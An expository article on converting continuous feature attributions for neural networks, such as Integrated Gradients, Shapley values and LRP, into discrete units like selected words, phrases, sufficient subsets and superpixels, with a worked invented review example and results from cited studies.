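# Turning continuous feature attributions into discrete, interpretable units

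## What an attribution says and what discrete units can add

Feature attribution is a family of techniques for explaining single predictions of a machine-learning model, most often a neural network. An attribution method gives each part of the input, such as a pixel or a word, a real number for how much it contributed to the prediction. The number is positive if the part pushed the output up and negative if it pushed the output down. People usually view the scores as a heatmap, with the high-scoring parts coloured in. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a network that predicts a medical condition from a scan, where the scores could show a doctor which part of the image led to the result.

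Related work converts these numbers into discrete units, such as a list of selected words, a named shape, a recurring pattern, a concept like "red spot" or a logical statement. Discretisation is any step that replaces continuous quantities with a choice from a countable set. Its purpose in this field is to show what the evidence is as well as where it lies.

Take an invented example. A sentiment model, which scores reviews from negative to positive, receives the sentence "The plot is thin but the acting shines". It outputs 0.60, where a blank sentence would get 0. An attribution method returns these scores, as invented as the model:

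| The | plot | is | thin | but | the | acting | shines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.05 | 0 | −0.60 | +0.10 | 0 | +0.25 | +0.90 |

They sum to 0.60. "Shines" counts most in favour, "thin" most against.

### How the scores come about

Integrated Gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, starts from a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of evidence: a black image, say, or a row of zeros in place of each word. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the real input $x$. At every point on the way it takes the gradient, which is the rate at which the output $F$ changes when component $i$ of the input changes slightly. It then averages the gradients and multiplies by the distance that component $i$ has travelled:

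$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The gradient at the input alone can miss a feature's contribution. Suppose a function rises steadily from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so it gives $x$ no credit, even though moving from 0 to 2 raised the output by 1. Along the path, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. Multiplying the average gradient of one half by the distance of 2 gives $x$ its full credit of 1. In practice, a program estimates the average from the gradients at 20 to 300 points. A language model represents each word as a vector, so the program scores every number in the vector and sums these scores to get one score for the word.

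Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players who earned it. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that six existing explanation methods share one additive form, and that only Shapley values satisfy three natural conditions on it. Write $v(S)$ for the model's output when only the features in the set $S$ are present, $N$ for the set of all features and $d$ for their number. The score of feature $i$ is

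$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The term in square brackets is the difference that feature $i$ makes when it joins the group $S$. The fraction is the probability that exactly this group comes before $i$ when the features arrive in random order. A word's Shapley value is therefore the average difference it makes over all the orders in which the sentence's words could be added. Eight words have 256 subsets, which a computer can easily evaluate. An image has far too many, so programs sample them. The user must also decide how to represent an absent word. Replacing it with a neutral filler and averaging over the words likely to appear there generally give different scores when features are correlated.

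*Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2021) describes layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which takes the output score from a network's forward pass and passes it back, layer by layer, to the input. Each neuron divides its share among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed to its activation, and passes on as much as it receives. LRP needs only one backward pass. On the image network VGG-16, Samek and colleagues got 204 explanations a second from LRP and 5.8 from Integrated Gradients. LRP also gives every internal neuron a relevance score, which makes it a natural starting point for explanations in terms of internal concepts.

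Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP can assign different scores to two networks that compute the same function. This is a defect if we care only about how outputs depend on inputs, but someone who wants to know how a particular network arrived at its output may well expect the scores to differ.

All three methods are designed for conservation, meaning that the scores add up to the model's output or to its difference from the baseline. (LRP achieves this exactly only when the network has no bias terms, the constants that a neuron adds to its inputs.) Conservation doesn't make the scores informative, since giving each of the eight words 0.075 would also conserve 0.60 and would explain nothing. Sensible methods can also divide the same total differently. If a model outputs the smaller of its two inputs, the baseline is (0, 0) and the inputs are 1 and 3, Integrated Gradients assigns the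 whole rise to the smaller input, while Shapley values split it evenly. The baseline matters as much as the method. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example of a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. With baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives each input one half, but with baseline (1, 0), it gives the first input nothing and the second everything. A table of scores therefore means little without its method and baseline. The survey also cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

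### Fidelity and plausibility

Fidelity, which many papers call faithfulness, is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a person. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call it dangerous to confuse the two, since an explanation that convinces people but misdescribes the model may be the worst kind. Their example is a separate text generator trained on human-written explanations, whose output is convincing because it resembles human reasoning, though nothing ties it to the model being explained. In the invented review, a high score for "shines" would look right to any English speaker even if the model were responding to the length of the sentence.

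Researchers have no list of a network's true reasons to compare an attribution with, so they test it by changing the input. The deletion test, as defined in *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018), removes pixels from an image in order of their scores, highest first, and plots the probability of the predicted class. A steep fall, and so a small area under the curve, counts in favour of the scores. The insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and adds the highest-scored pixels first, so a fast rise in the probability counts in favour of the scores.

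Both tests give the model inputs unlike those it saw in training. Petsiuk and colleagues note that a model may label an oval patch of pixels on a plain canvas "balloon" whatever the patch contains, so they start insertion from a blurred image. Samek and colleagues found that a method can do well on deletion even when its explanation misses most of the object. Integrated Gradients produced the steepest initial fall in score of the three methods they compared, but a photograph of a mountain dog that had lost 10% of its pixels, and most of its score, still looked almost unchanged. The method had found the pixels to which the network was most sensitive, and removing them had in effect created an adversarial example, an input that fools the network without looking different to a person.

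For text, two related measures are standard. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of texts in which people have marked the supporting evidence, define them for a selection $r$ of words from an input $x$, with $m$ for the probability of the class that the model originally predicted:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r) \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r)$$

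Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's score after removing the selected words, and should be high. Sufficiency is the drop after keeping only those words and, despite its name, should be low. If the selected words are "acting" and "shines", comprehensiveness compares the full review with "The plot is thin but the", and sufficiency compares it with "acting shines". Neither reads much like a normal sentence, so the balloon problem arises here too.

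The formulas require a selected set of words, but an attribution supplies only scores. DeYoung and colleagues therefore keep only some number of top-scoring words before they measure anything, so the ordinary test of a continuous explanation already includes a discretisation step. Their results also show that the more plausible explanation can be the less faithful one. On movie reviews, they compared attention weights, which a network computes internally to weight its words, with LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model to the network's responses around one input. Attention agreed better with the words people had marked (0.417 against 0.280 on a scale up to 1), while LIME had the higher comprehensiveness (0.187 against 0.129). But on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, LIME scored higher on both measures. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (November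 2026) still describes fidelity as an open validation problem, because each proxy rests on its own assumptions and the results vary with the task and the model.

### Where, but not what

Even when its scores pass every test, a heatmap can leave its reader unsure what the network used. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) shows a heatmap for a photograph that a network correctly labelled as a Northern Flicker, a kind of woodpecker. The heatmap highlights the head, especially the black eye and a red stripe, but it doesn't show whether the stripe's colour, its shape or both mattered, or how much the feathers contributed. Heatmaps of other birds don't help, because almost all of them highlight the head or upper body whatever the species. Achtibat and colleagues argue that a heatmap superimposes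 many internal processes. A detector for red and a detector for stripes may both draw on the same pixels, and the heatmap shows only the sum, so a reader can't separate their contributions.

*CE-FAM* (Kuroki and Yamasaki, 2025) still makes almost the same complaint to motivate its method. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) adds that there is no agreement on which question a heatmap is supposed to answer. "Why a husky?" and "why a husky and not a shih-tzu?" require different evidence, and an unlabelled heatmap could be meant to answer either.

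This is less of a problem for text, because words, unlike pixels, already mean something to the reader. But a word's score still doesn't show how the model uses the word. "Thin" is a flaw when it describes a plot but a strength when it describes a laptop, and a score of −0.60 on "thin" doesn't show whether the model takes "plot" into account. The +0.10 on "but" is even harder to interpret, because the model may treat the word as a faint sign of praise in itself or use it to discount whatever came before.

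### What can become discrete

Papers on this subject use "discrete" for operations that have little in common beyond the word.

| What becomes discrete | Operation | In the invented review |
|---|---|---|
| The scores | Each score becomes one of a few values | "shines": for; "thin": against; the rest: ignore |
| The input | Small parts merge into larger pieces, or match items on a list | "plot is thin", "acting shines" |
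| The internal representation | A vector inside the network gives way to the nearest entry in a codebook, a finite set of vectors | the vector for "shines" becomes an entry that also covers "sparkles" and "dazzles" |
| Patterns across many explanations | Similar attributions from different inputs form a group | reviews that concede a fault and then praise |

Discretising the scores leaves the model unchanged but discards magnitudes. If only "thin" and "shines" survive, their scores add up to 0.30, and the other 0.30 is a residual that the chosen units do not account for. Merging words into phrases can preserve the total. "Plot is thin" gets −0.65, "acting shines" gets +1.15, and the leftover "but" keeps its 0.10. However, these sums can differ from the Shapley values computed with each phrase as a single player. Discretising the internal representation is the most intrusive step. If the codebook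 entry replaces the original vector in the computation, the result is a different network, and its output for the review may no longer be 0.60. Groups of similar attributions describe patterns in a model's behaviour across a dataset, and they explain a single review only once someone has matched it to a group.

*Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (Sanyal and Ren, 2021) changes the path along which gradients are computed and, despite its title, does none of these four things. Ordinary Integrated Gradients follows a straight line between a word's vector and the baseline. That line runs through regions where no word lies, so the gradients there come from inputs the model never learned to handle. Sanyal and Ren bend the path so that its points stay near the vectors of real words. Their attributions were better than those of ordinary Integrated Gradients and three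 other methods in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. The output is still one continuous score per word, and the scores still sum to the difference from the baseline. For their study with human readers, they displayed the scores as a heatmap, with highlights of varying intensity.

### Where new information has to come from

Discrete units look more expressive than a row of numbers, and it is tempting to think that a clever enough conversion could extract the "what" from the "where". It cannot. Let $a$ be the list of scores for a sentence and $g$ any fixed rule that converts such lists into units. If two models produce the same $a$ for the sentence, they also produce the same $g(a)$. Any difference between the models that is missing from the scores is missing from the units too. Information theory knows this as the data-processing inequality. With $M$ for the model and $I$ for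 mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another,

$$I\big(M;\,g(a)\big) \le I(M;\,a)$$

A reader who sees the sentence next to the scores does not escape the limit, since the sentence is the same for both models.

A full description of how the invented model responds to every subset of its eight words, relative to the blank sentence, takes $2^8 - 1 = 255$ numbers, but there are only 8 Shapley values. Sarpong and Commey give the general count as $2^d - 1$ dimensions for $d$ features. Because the Shapley formula is linear, there are $255 - 8 = 247$ independent ways to change the model's responses without changing any score. For instance, a model that needs two words together can receive the same scores as a model that needs only one of them.

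Converting scores into units may still be worthwhile because people do not absorb everything they see. Samek and colleagues used the compressed file size of a heatmap as a rough measure of how much a viewer has to take in. On VGG-16, Integrated Gradients heatmaps averaged 5,795 bytes and had information in every pixel, while heatmaps from a method that covers one patch of the image at a time averaged 698 bytes. The statement "shines and acting outweigh thin" contains less information than eight decimals and is easier to remember.

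An explanation that goes beyond the scores needs another source of information: a dataset, the network's internal states, further queries to the model, or a human vocabulary. Achtibat and colleagues combined three of these in the woodpecker example. They used the network's internal states to split the relevance among the channels of a hidden layer, each of which responds to its own kind of feature. They then searched a dataset for other images in which a given channel had been most relevant. Finally, they looked at those images and named one channel "red spot" and another "black eyes". By their own account, these names rest on a subjective reading of the examples.

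Kuroki and Yamasaki's method takes its vocabulary of concepts from CLIP, a separate model trained to match images with captions. A side branch attached to the classifier learns to imitate CLIP's representation of an image, and the method reads concepts such as colours, materials and object parts from that branch. To measure how much a concept contributes, the method masks the channels most important for that concept and records how far the classifier's score falls. A large fall is good evidence that the classifier relies on those channels, but weaker evidence that it uses them to detect what the label names, because the label came from CLIP.

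## Selecting which evidence to keep

The simplest way to make an attribution discrete is to keep some parts of the input and drop the rest. Each part's real-valued score becomes 1 if the explanation includes that part and 0 if it doesn't. The important choice is the rule for deciding which parts to keep, and most work in practice uses one of four rules.

A fixed threshold keeps every part whose score reaches some magnitude. On the review, a threshold of 0.2 keeps "thin" (−0.60), "acting" (+0.25) and "shines" (+0.90). Raising it to 0.3 drops "acting", which has the second-highest positive score. The scores give no reason to prefer 0.2 over 0.3, and a value that suits one input may keep everything or nothing on another. One remedy is to derive the threshold from the scores. *Shared Interest* (Boggust, Hoover and colleagues, 2022) compared heatmaps with image regions that people had marked,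 and for gradient heatmaps it kept the pixels more than one standard deviation above the image's mean score. On the review, this method sets the threshold at about 0.55 and keeps "thin" and "shines".

Top-k keeps the k highest scores, so the length of the explanation is fixed in advance, whether the evidence is in one word or spread across twenty. The user has to choose whether to rank by magnitude or by signed score. In the review, the top two words by magnitude are "shines" and "thin", while the top two by signed score are "shines" and "acting", which makes the review look like pure praise.

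The third rule adds parts from largest to smallest magnitude until they hold a chosen share of the total magnitude. "Shines" and "thin" hold 1.50 of 1.90, or 79%. With a target of 75%, the rule stops there, but with a target of 80% it also adds "acting", which raises the share to 92%. This share is measured against total magnitude, so it can differ from the portion of the output that the selection explains. "Shines" and "thin" account for only 0.30 of the output's 0.60, because "thin" adds to the total magnitude but subtracts from the output.

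| Rule | Words kept | Sum of their scores | Share of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude at least 0.2 | thin, acting, shines | 0.55 | 92% |
| Magnitude at least 0.3 | thin, shines | 0.30 | 79% |
| Top 2 by magnitude | thin, shines | 0.30 | 79% |
| Top 2 by signed score | acting, shines | 1.15 | 61% |
| 80% of magnitude | thin, acting, shines | 0.55 | 92% |

### Subsets that preserve the prediction

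These rules look only at the scores. The fourth goes back to the model and looks for the smallest set of parts that is enough to produce the same prediction. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, use the term "sufficient reason" for any set with this property, whatever its size. Let $S$ be the set of parts to keep, $\bar S$ the rest, and $f(x_S; z_{\bar S})$ the model's class scores when the parts in $S$ keep their values from the input $x$ and the others take replacement values $z$. Then $S$ is sufficient with respect to $z$ if

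$$\arg\max_j f(x_S; z_{\bar S})_j = \arg\max_j f(x)_j$$

A set passes if the highest-scoring class stays the same. This test is stricter in form than the sufficiency measure of DeYoung and colleagues because each set either passes or fails, but a set can pass even if the probability of that class drops sharply.

The condition has three versions, which differ in how they choose the replacement values $z$. The baseline version uses one fixed $z$, such as a black image or a language model's mask token. The probabilistic version draws $z$ at random and requires the class to stay the same with probability at least $1-\delta$. The robust version requires the class to stay the same for every $z$ within a distance $\epsilon$ of the original input.

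Suppose the invented model adds up the scores of the words present and classifies a review as positive if the sum is above zero. When the other words are replaced with blanks, "shines", "acting" and "but" (score 0.10) are each sufficient alone. The smallest sufficient subset is therefore not unique, and one of them, "but", makes no sense as an explanation.

The number of subsets to check doubles with every added word. Bassan and colleagues prove that finding a smallest sufficient subset is NP-complete for the baseline version on networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive values on and turn negative ones into zero. They place the other two versions in complexity classes that are probably harder still. For $n$ features and any $\epsilon > 0$, it is also NP-hard to guarantee a baseline-sufficient set within a factor of $n^{1-\epsilon}$ of the smallest. Keeping every feature already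 gives a set within a factor of $n$, so this result rules out nearly every useful guarantee. These are worst-case results, so heuristics may still do well on particular networks.

The usual heuristic lets the attribution guide the search:

1. Rank the parts from the highest score to the lowest.
2. Start with nothing selected.
3. Add the next part in the ranking and run the model on the selection.
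4. Stop if the prediction meets the condition. Otherwise, return to step 3.

Adding words one at a time, from the highest score down, takes at most $n$ rounds for $n$ words. Boggust and colleagues used a version of this procedure on beer reviews, adding words until the model reached its original prediction with 85% confidence. In a purely additive model, the procedure finds a smallest set, because no other $k$ words can sum to more than the top $k$. When words interact, the set can be larger than necessary, because the procedure never removes a high-scoring word that turns out to be unnecessary.

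A claim of sufficiency also depends heavily on what replaces the dropped parts. Bassan and colleagues trained networks to output a sufficient subset alongside each prediction, penalizing subsets that were insufficient or large. On images of handwritten digits, one such network kept 1.42% of the pixels. Its prediction stayed the same in 99.28% of test images when an attacker could shift each remaining pixel by up to 0.12, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the remaining pixels were set to black, it stayed the same in 11.82%. A shift of 0.12 leaves most of the digit visible, so the selected pixels did not determine the prediction on their own.

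Their results on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, are similar. With random replacements close to the original values, subsets of 9.40% of the pixels preserved 87.92% of predictions. With replacements from the whole range of pixel values, a separately trained network kept 50.75% of the pixels but preserved only 15.95% of predictions. A claim that certain pixels are sufficient therefore means little unless it specifies the replacement rule and its range.

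### How much the rule matters

The choice of k, the number of top-scoring words kept, can decide the outcome of a comparison between methods. In *Learning to Explain*, Mihaila (2026) trained a small network, ExpNet, to predict from a language model's attention weights which words people would mark as the reason for a label. Mihaila compared it with twelve attribution methods, keeping each method's top k words and excluding negative scores. For each dataset, k was the average number of marked words in the training examples, which was 3 for film reviews, 9 for hate speech and 15 for sentences with grammatical errors.

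With k = 15, the twelve methods selected almost every word in the grammar sentences. They found between 88% and 100% of the words that annotators had marked, but only about a fifth of the words they selected were correct. The large k also nearly erased the differences between the methods. Their F1 scores, which combine the two rates, ranged from 0.323 to 0.356, compared with 0.133 to 0.350 on film reviews, where k was 3.

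ExpNet instead kept every word to which it gave a probability of at least 0.5, and its F1 score on the grammar sentences was 0.468. Some gradient-based methods did slightly better than ExpNet on those sentences under a ranking measure that needs no cut-off, so some of ExpNet's lead in F1 probably comes from its selection rule. All of these figures measure agreement with people, so they assess plausibility and not fidelity.

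Thresholds behave differently when the network can adapt to them. The self-explaining networks of Bassan and colleagues give each pixel a number between 0 and 1 and keep those that reach a threshold $\tau$. On CIFAR-10, the researchers varied $\tau$ from 0.1 to 0.9 and trained a new network for each value:

| Threshold $\tau$ | Pixels kept | Predictions preserved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.96% | 73.88% |
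| 0.3 | 2.55% | 81.26% |
| 0.5 | 9.08% | 87.54% |
| 0.7 | 11.80% | 96.44% |
| 0.9 | 6.65% | 86.43% |

Raising the threshold $\tau$ on a fixed list of scores can only shrink the selection. But in this experiment the selection is about three times as large at 0.7 as at 0.1, because each network learned its scores with the threshold already in place. The experiment shows that training is sensitive to $\tau$, but not how changing the threshold would affect an existing heatmap.

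The rule matters least when a few parts hold most of the weight. Zhang and Cai (2025), in *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation*, used hospital notes to correct for differences between treated and untreated patients when estimating the effect of a treatment. Their selector gives each token (a word or a piece of one) a weight. The notes averaged 263 tokens, but half of the weight fell on about six of them, and the top ten held 85.5%. Zhang and Cai tried five ways of cutting the list:

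| Rule | Tokens kept on average | Average error of the estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| No cut, all weights | 262.8 | 0.249 |
| More than the average weight | 16.1 | 0.247 |
| More than twice the average weight | 9.0 | 0.245 |
| 90% of total weight | 31.9 | 0.255 |
| Top 20 | 20.0 | 0.251 |
| Top 50 | 50.0 | 0.248 |

The errors in the table come from one of their three estimators, and the errors from the other two also changed little. But the agreement is between estimates of a treatment effect. The experiment didn't compare explanations, and a reader who sees nine highlighted tokens gets a different explanation from one who sees fifty. The evidence was also concentrated by design, since the researchers had simulated the treatments and outcomes from a few keywords such as "sepsis" and "shock". In a further test where the relevant signal depended on the whole note, selection raised the average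 error of a second estimator from 0.134 to 0.288. It had reduced that estimator's error from 0.258 to 0.172 when the signal lay in 43 words.

Whether a short selection exists depends on the model. In *Are Compact Rationales Free?*, Jung, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied seven classifiers that label microscope slides of lung, breast and prostate tissue by combining evidence from hundreds of small image tiles. They revealed the tiles to each classifier in ranked order and counted how many it needed to give the correct label with at least 90% probability. They tested each classifier with its own ranking (or a stand-in where it had none) and with one from a small selector that they trained while leaving the classifier unchanged.

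For the TransMIL classifier, the selector cut the average number of tiles needed from 7.33 to 3.21 on lung slides and from 16.5 to 10.62 on prostate slides. For ABMIL, the selector's ranking raised the average from 1.10 to 3.21 on breast slides. These averages leave out slides on which the classifier never reached 90%, which in one case were about 40% of the total. They also hide wide variation between slides. TransMIL needed one tile on one lung slide that Jung and colleagues illustrate and 103 on another, so no single k suits both.

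They also tested randomly chosen tiles. TransMIL separated the two types of lung cancer with an AUC of 0.974 using every available tile, 0.969 using 32 random tiles, and 0.954 using the selector's 32 tiles (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). A small sufficient set was easy to find because evidence was spread almost everywhere. Consistent with this, removing the selector's 256 highest-ranked tiles lowered the probability of the correct label by only 0.046 on average. The prediction hardly depended on those tiles, so an explanation that displayed them as "the evidence" would be misleading, even though it passed the sufficiency test.

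### Guarantees of stability

A sufficient selection can also stop giving the same prediction once some of the dropped evidence is added back. In an example from *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (Xue, Alur and Wong, 2023), an image classifier labels a photograph "goldfish" and gives the same label when it receives only the quarter of the image with the highest Shapley-based scores. Adding one more square patch to that quarter changes the label to "axolotl".

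They call a selection stable if the predicted class stays the same whichever dropped parts are added back. In the additive version of the review, "shines" is stable because the sum is 0.25 even with "thin" and "plot" restored. "Acting" is sufficient but unstable, since restoring "thin" brings the sum to −0.35. The same problem rules out "but", the absurd candidate that sufficiency allowed.

With $k$ of $n$ parts selected, there are $2^{n-k}$ combinations of the remaining parts to check. Xue and colleagues therefore use two weaker properties. Incremental stability with radius $r$ means that adding up to $r$ parts to the selection doesn't change the predicted class. Decremental stability with radius $r$ means that removing up to $r$ unselected parts from the full input doesn't change it.

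To guarantee either property, they replace the classifier with a smoothed one. It makes many copies of the input, keeps each part of each copy with probability $\lambda$ and blanks it otherwise, then averages the original classifier's outputs. Adding one part to a selection can affect only the copies that keep this part, a fraction $\lambda$ of them, so no class probability can move by more than $\lambda$. The gap between the top two classes, with probabilities $g_A$ and $g_B$, therefore shrinks by at most $2\lambda$ per added part, and the class is safe up to a radius of

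$$r = \frac{g_A - g_B}{2\lambda}$$

The probabilities come from the selected parts alone for incremental stability and from the full input for decremental stability. Xue and colleagues build the selection with the greedy procedure above and stop once the selection has the required radii.

The formula also implies a tradeoff between the strength of the guarantee and how much input the classifier sees. If $\lambda$ is 1/4 and the top two classes have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the radius is 1.6, which covers one added part. Even with complete certainty, it would cover only two. A guarantee against ten additions requires $\lambda$ to be 0.05 or less, so the original classifier has to work from a twentieth of the selected parts at a time. Less input usually makes the classifier less confident, which narrows the gap between the top two probabilities and reduces the radius.

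Xue and colleagues report that smoothing reduces accuracy only slightly in their experiments on images and text. But the guarantee holds for the smoothed classifier, which is a different function from the user's original classifier. It also doesn't limit how much of the input is selected. Selecting the entire input is perfectly stable, and the greedy search may have to select much of it before meeting the condition.

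### When a selection is enough

Keeping some parts of the input and dropping the rest works well when each part means something by itself, a few parts matter much more than the rest, and the reader mainly wants to know where to look. It can also answer a yes-or-no question about the model, such as whether a prediction stays the same when a patient's name is removed.

A plain selection loses the sign of the evidence. Highlighting "thin" and "shines" in the same colour hides their opposite effects on the prediction. Dropping negative scores, as Mihaila did, makes every highlighted word a reason in favour, but hides any evidence against the film. A third mark for "against" is a simple fix, but it doesn't restore magnitude. With +1 for "shines" and −1 for "thin", the review looks evenly balanced, though the model gave it 0.60.

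Interactions between features are harder to recover. In a model that outputs 1 if either "acting" or "shines" is present, each word has a Shapley value of 0.5. The values are the same in a model that outputs 1 only if both are present, so every threshold selects the same words for the two models. A search for sufficient subsets can distinguish them because it queries the models again, finding {acting} and {shines} for the first and {acting, shines} for the second. The explanation shows this difference only if it lists the subsets separately, since highlighting all the words involved would give the same result for both models.

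Selection also separates words that belong together. Every rule in the table for the invented review keeps "thin" but drops "plot", whose own score is only −0.05, so the selected words no longer show what was thin.

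## Choosing units in the input: phrases, shapes and dictionary patterns

One way to keep "plot" and "thin" together is to score them as a group. The group becomes the interpretable unit and gets a single score. Sokol and Flach (2024), in *Interpretable representations in explainable AI*, point out that the choice of unit defines the question an explanation answers. A score for "thin" shows how much one adjective changed the prediction, while a score for "The plot is thin" shows how much the whole complaint did. The invented review allows at least three versions:

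| Units | Scores |
|---|---|
| Eight words | 0, −0.05, 0, −0.60, +0.10, 0, +0.25, +0.90 |
| Two clauses | "The plot is thin" −0.65; "but the acting shines" +1.25 |
| One sentence | +0.60 |

Each row adds up to 0.60, so conservation can't be used to choose between them. The clauses show praise outweighing a complaint, which is close to how a person would summarise the review. The whole-sentence score only repeats the model's output and doesn't show this conflict. A mildly positive review with no criticism could get the same score.

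### Phrases and sentences

The clause scores in the table are sums of word scores. The alternative is to treat each clause as one player and compute its Shapley value by adding and removing whole clauses. *More Than Words* (Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) calls the first method indirect and the second direct.

The results can differ because a Shapley value divides every joint effect equally among the players involved. Suppose the model added an extra 0.30 only when "thin", "acting" and "shines" all appeared. With words as players, each word gets 0.10, so the first clause gets 0.10 in total and the second gets 0.20. With clauses as players, the effect needs both clauses, so each gets 0.15. If an effect involves only two words, both methods give each clause the same share. The methods therefore give different results only for effects that involve at least three words spread unevenly over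 the phrases.

Recomputing also takes much less computation, since two clauses have 4 combinations and eight words have 256. For longer texts, where programs have to sample the combinations, the number of combinations affects how stable the scores are. Zafar and colleagues ran the calculation ten times on each text and compared the top 25% of units between runs. With the direct method, the runs agreed more for sentences than for tokens in all twelve combinations of model and dataset, typically by 12 to 67 percentage points. With the indirect method, sentences often varied more than tokens. A likely reason is that the researchers allowed slightly more than 2,048 samples per text, enough to cover every combination of eleven sentences. The direct method then has no sampling error for short texts, while the indirect method sums word scores and so includes the error from every word.

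Zafar and colleagues also asked crowd workers to label texts in which the explanation highlighted about 10% of the words. On film reviews, the easier task, accuracy was highest without highlights, at 87%, compared with 84% with highlighted sentences and 80% with highlighted tokens. On Wikipedia articles, which workers had to label as promotional or neutral, accuracy was 62% without highlights, 65% with highlighted sentences and 61% with highlighted tokens. Workers were more accurate with sentences than with tokens on both tasks, but neither difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

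Larger units can also make the altered texts more natural. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes a software library that lets users define their own units. In its example, the prompt describes Dave, a lawyer who lives in Palm Coast, Florida, and a language model continues it with his hobbies. Removing "Palm" alone leaves a city name that doesn't fit Florida, and the model's response to that oddity can distort the score. The library can treat "Palm Coast" as one unit and replace it with another city, such as Seattle. It can also group the city with the state, or "Dave" with the pronoun "His", so that they are replaced together. This prevents test prompts that place Seattle in Florida or pair a replacement name such as "Sarah" with "His".

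The score for "Palm Coast" also depends on the baseline. With Seattle as the replacement, it measures the effect of living in Palm Coast rather than Seattle. When the units were scored separately, "Dave" got +0.47 for golf and −0.45 for cooking, and the scores for "His" had the same signs. This suggests that the model associates hobbies with gender, which would have been harder to see if each fragment of a word had its own score.

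Token scores also can't be compared directly across language models, because the models split words into tokens differently. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, therefore scored whole words when comparing models with three incompatible vocabularies. A blood pressure reading such as 68/40, which a tokenizer may split into several pieces, then counts as one unit in every model.

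*CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) lets users choose the units. The tool starts with words, sentences or paragraphs, and the user can make any phrase a separate unit. The tool then removes units in random combinations and collects ten answers from the language model for each altered text. It treats the share of answers that match a target, such as "no", as the model's output and uses these shares to estimate Shapley values.

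In the worked example, GPT-4o-mini has to decide whether to recommend a restaurant to a customer who loves beef but won't eat raw meat. The restaurant serves only steak tartare, which is raw, and the model correctly declines to recommend it. Sentence-level scores pick out the two relevant sentences but don't show whether the model took account of tartare being the only dish. The user therefore isolates phrases such as "signature and only dish", which have high scores. The fidelity score, based on insertion and deletion tests, rises from 0.77 to 0.96.

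Some of that rise may come from using smaller units, because ranking phrases can place the decisive words first without the rest of their sentence. Boyle and colleagues measure the tests by the percentage of words, rather than units, added or removed, because counting units would favour large groups. They also acknowledge a circularity, since the explanation and the test both rely on removing text.

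In a user study, ten people created explanations for tasks that included question answering, sentiment and long-document comprehension. Four machine-learning experts then compared these explanations with those from two automatic methods, PartitionSHAP and MExGen, which starts with coarse units and subdivides only the highest-scoring one. The experts found the human-made explanation most helpful in 64% of comparisons, MExGen's in 28% and PartitionSHAP's in 8%. The human-made share was highest, at 75%, for questions that require combining several facts, where the important phrases are rarely whole sentences.

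The percentages are rough because they come from only four judges, and helpfulness is closer to plausibility than to fidelity. Choosing units by hand also allows confirmation bias, since a user who expects a certain reason can isolate the phrase that expresses it. The fidelity score partly guards against this, because a badly chosen division should score lower. Creators without machine-learning experience also found the tool harder to use, rating its ease of use at 3.0 out of 7, compared with 5.0 for those with experience.

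### Regions of an image

Images have no spaces between units, so they are usually divided into superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours that a segmentation program finds automatically. LIME covers different combinations of superpixels and fits its linear model with one weight per superpixel. The boundaries of a superpixel need not match anything a person would name. It may contain half a dog's ear, or an ear together with part of a fence.

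Covering a superpixel should remove the information in it, but whether it does depends largely on the colour of the cover. LIME uses the superpixel's own average colour. Sokol and Flach tested different colours on a photograph that a network labels "Eskimo dog" with a probability of 84%, dividing it into 11 superpixels and covering all but one. With average colours, the probability was still 78%, because the result looked like a coarse mosaic of the original. With a different random colour for each superpixel, it was 56%, because the outlines remained visible. With black, it fell to 15%.

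They repeated the test on photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, to see how general the problem is. They divided each photograph into between 5 and 40 superpixels, covered growing numbers of them in random patterns, and compared eleven colouring rules. Average colours consistently hid the least information, while the other ten rules differed little. The gap widened with the number of superpixels, because a small patch is usually close to a single colour already, so replacing it with its average barely changes it. Finer units ought to give a more precise explanation, but they made removal by averaging less effective.

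These results cast doubt on a well-known demonstration of LIME, in which an explanation showed that a classifier told wolves from Eskimo dogs by the snow in the background. Replacing snow with its average colour gives an off-white patch that still looks like snow, so the prediction may hardly change even if the classifier relies on snow. Sokol and Flach conclude that explainers should avoid average colours. However, no single colour is neutral for every class, since a network may associate blue with sky or water.

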